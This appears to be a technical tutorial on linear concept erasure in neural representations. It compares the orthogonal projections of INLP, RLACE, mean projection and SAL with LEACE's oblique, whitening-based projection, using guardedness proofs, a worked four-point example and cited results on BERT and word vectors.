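# Oblique versus orthogonal projection in least-squares linear concept erasure

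## Linear concept erasure and the two kinds of projection

Linear concept erasure methods edit the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from them. The property might be the gender of the person in a biography or the part of speech of a word. The main methods use a projection, a linear map that flattens the space of vectors along certain directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) use orthogonal projections, which flatten at right angles. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses an oblique projection, which flattens at a slant that depends on the data. Both kinds can hide the same property from every linear classifier but still produce quite different edited vectors.

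### Representations, concepts and probes

A representation is a vector x of d numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for an input. In BERT, a small language model that many erasure studies use, d is 768. Capital X is the representation of an input picked at random from a dataset, so X is a random vector. A concept is a label or quantity Z that goes with each input and that someone may want to erase.

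A probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict Z from X. In the procedure that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, the original model first learns its own task, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Without training it further, the researcher collects its representations at one layer and fits a second model to predict another property from them, such as part-of-speech tags. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes a score wᵀx + a, where w is its weight vector and a is a constant.

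### Why researchers erase concepts

One motive for concept erasure is fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, gives the example of hiring and loan decisions that should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models that had looked fair in simpler tests showed race and gender bias of up to 12% in hiring decisions once the prompts included realistic details such as a company's culture.

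*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from chest X-ray representations. The erasure narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often classifiers missed disease, but an attacker could still tell about as well as before whether a patient's images were in the training data.

The other motive for erasing a concept is to find out whether a model uses it. A successful probe shows only that the concept is present in the representation. Belinkov points out that the original model's task plays no part in training the probe, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model relies on the concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing the concept and checking whether the model's predictions change.

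Their results on BERT show that a model's representations can contain information that the model barely uses. A linear probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, by contrast, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

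That second erasure, done with INLP, removed 264 directions, and some of the drop in accuracy could have come simply from removing so many. So Elazar and colleagues also removed 264 random directions, which left accuracy at 89.7%. The comparison is strong evidence that BERT uses part of speech. It also shows why an edit's side effects matter, because any other damage the edit does can be mistaken for evidence about the concept.

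Researchers now run the same test outside language. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) covers 945 combinations of model, clinical task and hand-crafted signal feature. Probes found the feature in 847 of them, and erasing it reliably reduced task performance in 648.

### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues defined the goal of erasure in terms of accuracy. Under their definition, a set of vectors guards Z if no linear classifier predicts Z better than guessing the majority class. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses loss instead, and the rest of the theory depends on this version. It says that X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant score, which is the same for every input. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the probe's score, such as squared error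 or the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

The two definitions differ. Suppose half the data belong to group A and have a score of exactly 0. The other half belong to group B, where 90% of the scores are 1 and 10% are −9. Both groups have mean 0, so by the argument below the score guards the group label. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 sorts 95% of the data correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when groups have equal means, a linear score can also be informative by AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. The paper adds that a probe with the lowest possible logistic loss on such data gives a constant score. Since people nearly always train probes on a convex loss, the loss-based definition fits what probes do in practice.

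Its great convenience is that it reduces to a statement about averages. Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.

The link between means and covariances is a line of algebra. Write μ for the overall mean of X, and let Z be 1 for members of a class and 0 for everyone else, with p the share of members. Then

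Cov(X, Z) = p (E[X | Z = 1] − μ).

The left side is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. With several classes, Z has one such 0-or-1 component per class, and the same equation holds for each.

To get from equal means to guardedness takes Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is never less than the function at the average. Take any probe wᵀx + a and any convex loss ℓ. Within one class Z does not vary, so the average loss in that class is at least the loss at the class's average score, wᵀE[X | Z] + a. If all the class means equal μ, that average score is wᵀμ + a for every class. Averaging over the classes gives

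E[ℓ(wᵀX + a, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(wᵀμ + a, Z)].

The right side is the loss of a constant prediction. So for every probe there is a constant that does at least as well, which means X guards Z. With several classes, the probe has one score per class and the same argument applies.

For the opposite direction Belrose and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, and show that if a constant is the best linear predictor then the class means must coincide. Squared error gives a shorter proof. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X and let c be the column of covariances between X and a single numerical Z. Start from the best constant, the mean of Z, and add a small multiple ε of the score cᵀ(X − μ). The expected squared error becomes

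Var(Z) − 2ε‖c‖² + ε² cᵀΣc.

If c is not zero, a small enough positive ε brings this below Var(Z), so a linear predictor does better than the best constant. The same calculation applies to quantitative concepts, such as brightness or age in years. For those, guardedness is defined against regression with squared error, and zero covariance is still the test.

Guardedness holds on the data used to fit the edit, but only approximately on new data. It does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors with INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

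Later layers of a model are nonlinear too. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erased the spatial extent of galaxies from the output of a model's first block. A linear probe there dropped from an R² of 0.903 to 0, but a probe after the next block's attention step recovered the property with an R² of 0.909. At the end of the model, a probe for redshift (a stand-in for a galaxy's distance) still fell from 0.918 to 0.865, several times the loss from a control edit with shuffled labels.

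Guardedness over a whole dataset does not guarantee guardedness within its parts. For example, a set of biographies can guard gender overall while the subset about nurses does not. He and colleagues prove that when a binary concept is associated with a binary task label, no edit can guard the concept both overall and within each task class unless it destroys the linear signal for the task.

### The condition PC = 0

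The methods at issue here use affine edits, which replace x by Px + b for some d × d matrix P and fixed vector b. Let C be the matrix of covariances between X and Z, with one column for each component of Z (so C is just c when there is one). Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and a matrix multiplying X comes out in front:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z) = PC.

The edited representation therefore guards Z if and only if PC = 0. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) calls this the kernel constraint. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero, so PC = 0 means that the kernel of P contains every column of C.

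For a yes-or-no concept, those columns all lie along the difference between the two class means. Researchers also use this vector for steering, adding it to a model's representations to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of steering on this link to erasure.

PC = 0 is a weak requirement. The zero matrix satisfies it by erasing everything, but many other matrices satisfy it while erasing less.

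### Kernel and range

A projection is a matrix P with P² = P, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Its range is the subspace on which points land. In two dimensions, a projection onto a line through the origin moves every point parallel to a fixed direction until it reaches the line. The line is the range, and the fixed direction spans the kernel. Points already on the line do not move.

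A projection onto a line is orthogonal if it moves points at right angles to the line, and oblique if it moves them at any other angle. Similarly, a bird's shadow on flat ground falls straight below it when the sun is directly overhead, and off to the side in the evening. A projection matrix P satisfies P² = P, and the projection is orthogonal exactly when P is also symmetric.

Now fix the tracks and let the line turn. This is the position that PC = 0 leaves us in. With one concept direction c, and a kernel no larger than it has to be, every permitted projection has the form

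P = I − c vᵀ / (vᵀc)

for some vector v with vᵀc ≠ 0. Here I is the identity matrix, and v is the vector at right angles to the range. Setting v = c gives the orthogonal projection. Any v that is not a multiple of c gives an oblique one. Only the direction of v matters, so there are d − 1 free numbers to choose, or 767 for a representation the size of BERT's.

The edit moves x by −c (vᵀx)/(vᵀc), which is a multiple of c for any v. The choice of v therefore affects only how far each point moves along c.

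In linear concept erasure, the direction in which the projection moves points is fixed, but the line it moves them onto, its range, is not. Belrose and colleagues observe that one may therefore choose whichever range keeps the average movement small. Ravfogel and colleagues defend orthogonal projection on the grounds that the perpendicular is the shortest way from a point to a line, but that argument applies only when the line is already given.

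The angle between range and kernel affects directions that someone may want to keep. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates the effect on such a direction, given by a unit vector u whose dot product with a unit vector along c is ρ. Removing c orthogonally shrinks u to length √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.6. An oblique projection whose range contains u leaves u unchanged, but it must stretch some other vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 in this example. This minimum grows without limit as u and c come closer to parallel.

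Researchers use both kinds of projection, sometimes under nearly the same name. Zhang and colleagues erased galaxy size with LEACE. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* describes its method as "LEACE-style", but uses an orthogonal projection that removes the main directions in C and never estimates Σ. According to Holstege and colleagues, LEACE, their own method and an orthogonal method called spectral attribute removal (SAL) all have the same kernel, the column space of C, and differ only in the range.

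### A dataset of four points

Belrose and colleagues include an example small enough to work by hand. The representation has two components. The first, X₁, and the concept, Z, are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second component is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. That gives four equally likely points:

| X₁ | Z | X₂ = X₁ + Z | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
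| 1 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | (−1, −2) |

Both components have mean zero, so their variances and covariance are averages of products. X₁ has variance 1, and X₂ has variance (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. Their covariance is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

X₁ is independent of the concept Z, so their covariance is 0. X₂ has covariance 1 with Z, which gives c = (0, 1). The two points with Z = 1 average to (0, 1) and the two with Z = −1 average to (0, −1), so the class means also differ only vertically.

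The data do not guard Z. Since X₂ − X₁ = Z, a probe with weight vector w = (−1, 1) recovers Z exactly. The vectors w and c point in different directions. X₁ carries no information about Z by itself, but the probe needs it to subtract its contribution from X₂.

For this dataset, PC = 0 means that P sends (0, 1) to zero, so the second column of P is zero. The nonzero matrices that also satisfy P² = P have rows (1, 0) and (q, 0), where q can be any number. Their kernel is always the vertical line. Their range is the line through the origin and (1, q), which can be any line except the vertical one. The projection is orthogonal when q = 0, where the range is horizontal, and oblique for every other q, but it guards Z perfectly in every case.

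### Edit size, the bias term and unrelated variance

Choosing q takes some further standard. The usual one is edit size, the mean squared distance between original and edited representations, E‖PX + b − X‖². It splits into two parts:

E‖(P − I)(X − μ)‖² + ‖Pμ + b − μ‖².

The first part depends on P and the spread of the data, and equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (P − I)Σ(P − I)ᵀ. The second is the squared distance by which the edit shifts the mean, and only this part depends on b. The best choice is b = μ − Pμ, which makes the second part zero. The edit then becomes μ + P(x − μ), which subtracts the mean, projects, and adds the mean back. The bias does not affect guardedness, since the condition PC = 0 does not involve b.

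In the four-point dataset, μ and the best b are both zero. Real representations often have means far from the origin, where the term matters. Suppose all four points move up by 10, so that μ = (0, 10), and b stays at zero. Because μ lies in the kernel, every permitted projection maps the mean to the origin, which adds 10² = 100 to the edit size whatever the value of q.

A second standard is what happens to unrelated variance, which is the variance of linear combinations uᵀX that have zero covariance with the concept Z. These are the combinations with uᵀC = 0. In the example, this condition forces the second entry of u to be zero, so the only unrelated combinations are multiples of X₁, which has variance 1. X₂ has variance 2, half from Z and half from X₁. Every permitted projection overwrites X₂ because the kernel is vertical.

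## How INLP and RLACE choose an orthogonal projection

An orthogonal projection that removes a single direction u has the form

P = I − uuᵀ/(uᵀu).

An orthogonal projection that removes a single direction u has the line along u as its kernel and everything at right angles to u as its range, so the choice of u determines both. INLP takes u from the weights of a trained probe. RLACE searches for the u whose removal most reduces the performance of the best possible probe. A simpler method, mean projection, uses the difference between the class means. For a yes-or-no concept, this difference is the only direction whose orthogonal removal gives linear guardedness in one step.

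### INLP step by step

INLP, from Ravfogel and colleagues, is still a standard method. *MANCE* (2026), which refines the edits of existing erasure methods, names INLP and LEACE as its examples of linear ones. For a yes-or-no concept, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from X and take its weight vector w₀.
2. Project every representation orthogonally onto the nullspace of w₀, which is the set of vectors x with w₀ᵀx = 0. This removes the direction w₀.
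3. Train a new probe on the projected data, take its weight vector w₁ and project that out too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the majority class.
5. Combine all the projections into one matrix, which projects onto the vectors that lie in every nullspace at once.

The product of INLP's projections is itself a projection, which is not true of all products of projections, because the probe directions are perpendicular to each other. After the first round the data have no component along w₀, so putting weight in that direction would not improve the next probe, and w₁ comes out perpendicular to w₀. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair of rounds. To avoid rounding errors in a long product, their code adds up the projections onto w₀, w₁ and so on, and computes the nullspace of the sum, which is the subspace that the product projects onto.

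The probe can be any linear classifier. A probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, so a single round can remove several directions.

### The nearest-point argument

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the orthogonal projection in step 2 does the least harm because it moves each point to the nearest point in the probe's nullspace. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues repeat this argument in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which introduced RLACE.

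The geometric argument is correct, but it only addresses how to disable one particular probe. A probe w gives every edited point Px the same score if wᵀPx = 0 for all x. This is equivalent to wᵀP = 0, so the range of P must be orthogonal to w. With that range fixed, orthogonal projection moves each point the shortest distance.

Guardedness requires Pc = 0 instead, which leaves the range free. Belrose and colleagues identify this as the gap in the argument.

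In the four-point dataset, the orthogonal projection that guards Z moves every point vertically onto the horizontal axis, which deletes X₂ and gives an edit size of 2. Moving the points vertically onto a line of slope ½ instead, so that (X₁, X₂) becomes (X₁, X₁/2), still guards Z. The four points then move by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which lowers the edit size to (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25.

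In a related defence, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) requires an orthogonal projection because it aims to preserve the distances between points. Orthogonal projections have the advantage of never increasing a distance, but they can shrink distances more than necessary. The points (1, 2) and (−1, −2) start 4.47 apart and end up 2 apart on the horizontal axis and 2.24 apart on the sloping line. For the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the horizontal axis keeps the distance at 2, while the sloping line stretches it to 2.24.

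An orthogonal projection matrix P is symmetric, so wᵀP = 0 and Pw = 0 are equivalent, whereas an oblique projection can satisfy one without the other. An orthogonal projection can therefore disable the probe w (wᵀP = 0) only by removing the data's component along w (Pw = 0), even if the class means differ in some other direction.

### Why one round is rarely enough

The probe's weights usually do point in some other direction. Take a probe that predicts Z by least squares. With weight vector w, its expected squared error is

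Var(Z) − 2wᵀc + wᵀΣw.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = c, so the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹c. INLP removes this vector, but guardedness requires removing c. After the first round, the covariance between the representation and Z is

Pc = c − w(wᵀc)/(wᵀw),

which is zero only if c is a multiple of w. That happens when c is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning a direction that Σ stretches without turning. It is always true of whitened data, where Σ is the identity, but it would be a coincidence in ordinary data.

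The two directions can be far apart. For example, two uncorrelated features might have variances 1 and 100, and each might have a correlation of 0.5 with a concept that takes the values +1 and −1. Then c = (0.5, 5), which points almost entirely along the second feature because of its larger scale. The probe's weights compensate for scale, so w = (0.5, 0.05), which points almost entirely along the first feature. The angle between c and w is about 79 degrees, and removing w leaves 98% of the length of c.

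In the four-point dataset, w = (−1, 1) and c = (0, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Since wᵀx equals Z at every point, the first round of INLP moves each point by −Z/2 times (−1, 1), a squared distance of only 0.5. The points land on the diagonal line through the origin, at (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), where both coordinates equal X₁ + Z/2. Each coordinate has covariance 0.5 with Z, so the edit does not guard Z. A cut-off at 1 on either coordinate still classifies three of the four points correctly.

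The second probe can only use the diagonal direction (1, 1), because the data no longer vary in any other. Projecting out that direction sends every point to the origin. INLP therefore achieves guardedness by deleting everything, and the mean squared change is 3, the total variance of the data.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. If every probe is a least-squares fit, the second is a combination of Σ⁻¹c and Σ⁻²c, the third also involves Σ⁻³c, and so on. After m rounds INLP has removed the span of the first m of these vectors, and the edit guards Z only once that span contains c. The number of rounds needed is the number of different variances (eigenvalues) among the eigenvectors of Σ that contribute to c. In real data the variances generally all differ and c has at least a small component along each eigenvector, so INLP would guard Z exactly only after removing every dimension.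 In practice it stops earlier, when the remaining signal is too weak for a new probe to find.

Other kinds of probe have a similar problem. Ravfogel and colleagues often used a support vector machine, a classifier that makes the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that when the classes are separable, only the points at their edges determine the classifier's weights, even if most of the data is in the interior. Projecting out those weights guarantees only that a linear classifier will make at least one mistake, which is much weaker than guardedness.

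### What INLP removes along the way

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied how these extra rounds affect features needed for another task. Their theory starts from a case that should suit INLP, where some components of the representation depend on the concept, others serve the main task, and the concept components alone are enough to classify the concept perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest points.

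Kumar and colleagues prove that even then, the probe puts weight on the task features whenever those features also separate the concept's classes among the points nearest the boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards the task features can't improve accuracy, which is already perfect, but it widens the margin by moving the boundary further from those points.

When INLP projects out the tilted weights, it changes the task features by an amount that depends on the concept. The proof shows that this mixing occurs in the first round and that later projections cannot undo it. Further rounds shrink the representation, and enough of them can destroy all the information in it. In the four-point dataset, the first coordinate starts as X₁, which is independent of Z, and one round of INLP turns it into X₁ + Z/2. A classifier that reads only this coordinate therefore becomes dependent on the concept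 after the edit.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. One dataset was MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". They trained the task classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so that it would not learn to use negation. Erasing negation should therefore not have affected the classifier.

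One study ran INLP on versions of the data in which the task label and the concept label agreed in 50% to 100% of examples. At every level of agreement above 50%, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. In two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to detect number words in artificial sentences, and the concept to erase was sentence length. When the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. At that point, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

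These experiments kept the task classifier frozen, so some of the lost accuracy may come from applying the old classifier to features that INLP has moved. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the last layer. Some of the mixing is also unavoidable if the task features correlate with the concept, because c then has a component along them and any edit that guards the concept must remove c. INLP differs in that it removes many other directions before it has dealt with c.

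### RLACE as a game between a probe and a projection

RLACE looks directly for the projection that leaves the best probe worst off. One player chooses an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions. The other trains a probe on the projected data. With ℓ as the probe's loss, the objective is

max over P of min over w and a of E[ℓ(wᵀPX + a, Z)].

The 2022 RLACE paper puts the minimum outside the maximum. Their order doesn't change the value if some permitted P guards Z, because the probe can always set w = 0 and predict a constant.

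For regression on a single quantity, Ravfogel and colleagues solve the game exactly. They stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix X and the centred labels in a vector y, and show that the best projection removes the direction Xᵀy, which is c multiplied by the number of examples. The projected representations then have zero covariance with the labels, so the regression's lowest squared error is the variance of the labels. No projection can raise it further, because predicting the mean label always achieves this error.

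This result also shows that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. The first INLP regressor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is Σ⁻¹c in matrix form. It generally points in a different direction from Xᵀy, so INLP takes at least two rounds even though removing one direction would be enough.

The problem comes from choosing directions by how well they predict the concept, because a good predictor has to correct for correlations between features. Iteration does not cause it, since Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that INLP is optimal if each round picks the unit vector whose score has the greatest covariance with the concept. For a single concept column, that vector is c itself.

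### The relaxation for classification

When Z is a class label, the natural loss is cross-entropy. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, write it out for labels 0 and 1. With s as the probe's score and σ(s) = eˢ/(1 + eˢ), it is

−E[Z log σ(s) + (1 − Z) log(1 − σ(s))].

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues had no closed-form solution for this loss, so they used gradient methods. The average of two orthogonal projections is usually not a projection, so a small gradient step leaves the permitted set. They therefore enlarged the set to include all such averages. An orthogonal projection that removes k of d directions has k eigenvalues equal to 0 and d − k equal to 1. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − k.

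The algorithm alternates between adjusting the probe to lower the loss and adjusting the matrix to raise it. If the matrix is then outside the Fantope, the algorithm subtracts the same number from all the eigenvalues and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, choosing the number so that the clipped eigenvalues have the right sum. At the end, it keeps the d − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and builds a proper projection from them.

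That last step is essential because a matrix in the Fantope may erase nothing. For example, in two dimensions, with one direction to remove, the Fantope includes the matrix that halves both coordinates. Doubling a probe's weights undoes this.

In the relaxed game, the loss is convex in the score and the score is linear in P, so for a fixed probe the loss is also convex in P. The player choosing P maximises the loss, so a convex–concave game would require the loss to be concave in P. Ravfogel and colleagues' description of the game as convex–concave, a type of game with good convergence theory, is therefore not quite right. They report that training did not converge smoothly, so they periodically freeze P, train a fresh probe to convergence and stop once that probe's accuracy falls to the majority rate.

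The method worked well in experiments on BERT's representations of short biographies. The representations were reduced to 300 dimensions, gender was erased, and a linear classifier was refitted to predict each person's profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| Edit | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
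| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% |

One round of INLP barely affected the gender probe, while RLACE reduced it to chance by removing a single direction. The number of directions removed does not fully explain INLP's damage. In the two rows with 100 directions, both methods discarded a third of the dimensions, but profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points with INLP and 1.9 with RLACE. This is probably because every round of INLP removes whatever still predicts gender, which is related to profession in these biographies. Once RLACE has neutralised gender, its objective does not favour any of the remaining directions.

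In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from INLP that gender in word vectors occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The RLACE results corrected this conclusion, since RLACE removed gender from the same kind of vectors by removing a single direction.

### The exact solution is mean projection

For a binary concept, the theory of guardedness gives the exact solution to the game that RLACE solves approximately. If P removes one direction u and the loss is cross-entropy, no choice of u can raise the probe's minimum loss above that of the best constant prediction, because the probe can always set w = 0.

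A projection reaches this ceiling only if the best constant is also the best linear predictor on the projected data. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues for cross-entropy, the two classes must then have the same mean after projection, which is the condition Pc = 0. But an orthogonal projection that removes only u sends nothing to zero except multiples of u. Therefore u must point along c, and the unique solution is

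P = I − ccᵀ/(cᵀc).

This method subtracts one class mean from the other and projects out the difference. It needs no game, relaxation or gradient steps.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed this edit in 2022 and named it mean projection. They arrived at it more informally, reasoning that two classes with the same centre are hard to tell apart. When they erased gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same accuracy.

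Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, 120 neighbours in all. Mean projection changed 8 of them and INLP changed 43.

INLP improved results on SimLex-999, which tests how well the similarity between word vectors matches human judgements, but the gain came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection raised it only to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478.

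Class means are sensitive to outliers, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues give examples in which a few extreme points skew the projection so that it no longer suits most of the data. They therefore also propose projecting out the difference between the classes' Tukey medians, a kind of multidimensional median. This gives close to the best possible guarantee on how many mistakes a classifier must make, but finding the medians takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The method also has a different goal from the loss-based definition of guardedness, which requires the class means to be equal, outliers included. Equal medians do not ensure equal means.

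### SAL and concepts with several classes

When C has several columns, an edit must remove all the directions they span. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which does this with a singular value decomposition of C. The decomposition produces perpendicular directions in representation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the concept. SAL removes the first k by orthogonal projection.

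The user sets k through a threshold on the singular values. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL guards the concept if k equals the rank of C, because the removed directions then span the columns of C. For a binary concept, the rank is 1 and SAL is the same as mean projection.

In Shao and colleagues' own experiment on GloVe, however, removing one direction had no effect on gender accuracy, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. One possible explanation is that the data were not centred. SAL's formula computes the average product of X and Z, which equals the covariance only if the data have mean zero. If they do not, and each gender has its own 0-or-1 label, the two columns of the resulting matrix are proportional to the two class means. The first direction then mostly captures what the means have in common, and the second captures the difference between them.

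With k classes, the rank of C is at most k − 1, because its columns add up to zero. INLP usually removes far more directions than this. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased three grammatical properties from BERT. For the 41 types of syntactic relation, INLP used 779 projections, more than BERT has dimensions, so some must have been redundant. Mean projection used 41, one per class. For 45 fine-grained parts of speech, INLP used 765 and mean projection 45, and for 12 coarse ones, the counts were 240 and 12.

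### The orthogonal methods on the four points

In the four-point dataset, mean projection removes the direction c = (0, 1). The points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both map to (1, 0), and the other two map to (−1, 0). Each of these locations then has one point with Z = 1 and one with Z = −1, so in this case no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept. SAL with k = 1 and the exact solution of the RLACE game give the same projection.

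| Edit | Directions removed | Covariance with Z afterwards | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The edit in the table that changes the data least does not guard Z. Of the two that do, mean projection makes the smaller change and leaves X₁ untouched. It is the only rank-1 orthogonal projection that guards Z, so no orthogonal method can achieve a mean squared change below 2 here. However, it deletes all of X₂, including the half of its variance that comes from X₁. LEACE keeps that half by using an oblique projection, which reduces the mean squared change to 1.

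## How LEACE uses whitening to choose an oblique projection

LEACE picks its edit by solving one optimization problem: among all affine edits that guard Z, find the one with the smallest edit size. In symbols, it minimises

E‖PX + b − X‖² subject to PC = 0.

For any P, the best b is μ − Pμ, so only P remains to be found. Subtracting the mean from the data makes both μ and b zero, so the derivation below assumes centred data.

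P can be any d × d matrix with PC = 0. The solution is a projection, usually an oblique one, although the problem does not require it to be. Belrose and colleagues give two proofs, and both begin by splitting the problem into d smaller ones.

### One least-squares problem per coordinate

Write pᵢ for the ith row of P. The ith coordinate of the edited vector is pᵢᵀX, so the edit size is a sum with one term per coordinate:

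E‖PX − X‖² = E(p₁ᵀX − X₁)² + … + E(p_dᵀX − X_d)².

The condition PC = 0 likewise splits into pᵢᵀC = 0 for each row. Since no term or condition involves more than one row, each row can be found separately. Row i gives the linear combination of X₁, …, X_d that is closest to Xᵢ in mean squared error among those that have zero covariance with Z.

In the four-point dataset the answer takes two lines. X₁ already has zero covariance with Z, so it is its own best approximation, and the first row of P is (1, 0). For X₂ = X₁ + Z, the permitted combinations are the multiples qX₁. Since X₁ and Z are independent with variance 1, the error is

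E(X₂ − qX₁)² = (1 − q)² + 1.

This is smallest at q = 1, so the second row of P is also (1, 0), and the edit sends (X₁, X₂) to (X₁, X₁). The points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both land on (1, 1), and the other two land on (−1, −1). Every point moves a distance of 1, so the edit size is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

LEACE uses X₁ to rebuild the part of X₂ that is unrelated to Z. The second coordinate duplicates the first, so the edited vector contains no more information than mean projection's output, (X₁, 0). But with LEACE, anything that reads only the second coordinate still receives X₁.

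For a general representation with one concept column c, the derivation relies on the least-squares probe w = Σ⁻¹c. Let s = wᵀX be its score, which is the best linear prediction of a centred Z. For any combination uᵀX,

Cov(uᵀX, s) = uᵀΣw = uᵀc = Cov(uᵀX, Z).

Every combination therefore has the same covariance with the probe's score s as with Z, so if one covariance is zero, the other is too. This helps because the edit can use only x. It can subtract multiples of s, which is computed from x, but not multiples of Z.

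Now regress Xᵢ on s. The slope is Cov(Xᵢ, s)/Var(s). Here Cov(Xᵢ, s) is cᵢ, the ith entry of c, and Var(s) = wᵀΣw = cᵀΣ⁻¹c. The residual is

rᵢ = Xᵢ − s cᵢ/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

A regression residual has zero covariance with the variable it was regressed on, so rᵢ has zero covariance with s and hence with Z. That makes it a permitted choice. To see that nothing beats it, take any other permitted combination t. The difference Xᵢ − t is the fitted part of the regression plus rᵢ − t, and these two pieces have zero covariance with each other. Their mean squares therefore add:

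E(Xᵢ − t)² = cᵢ²/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) + E(rᵢ − t)².

The first term does not depend on t, and the second is zero when t = rᵢ. This is Pythagoras' theorem with covariance in place of the dot product. The permitted combinations form a subspace, and rᵢ is the foot of the perpendicular from Xᵢ to that subspace.

Stacking the d residuals gives the whole edit. It subtracts c(wᵀx)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) from x, so

P = I − ccᵀΣ⁻¹/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

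Every projection that removes only c has the form I − cvᵀ/(vᵀc), and LEACE is the one with v = w.

A concept with several columns has several scores, CᵀΣ⁻¹X, and the same regression on all of them gives

P = I − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁺CᵀΣ⁻¹.

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where that is possible and returns zero on the rest. With class labels, the columns of C add up to zero, so CᵀΣ⁻¹C has no ordinary inverse and LEACE has to use the pseudoinverse.

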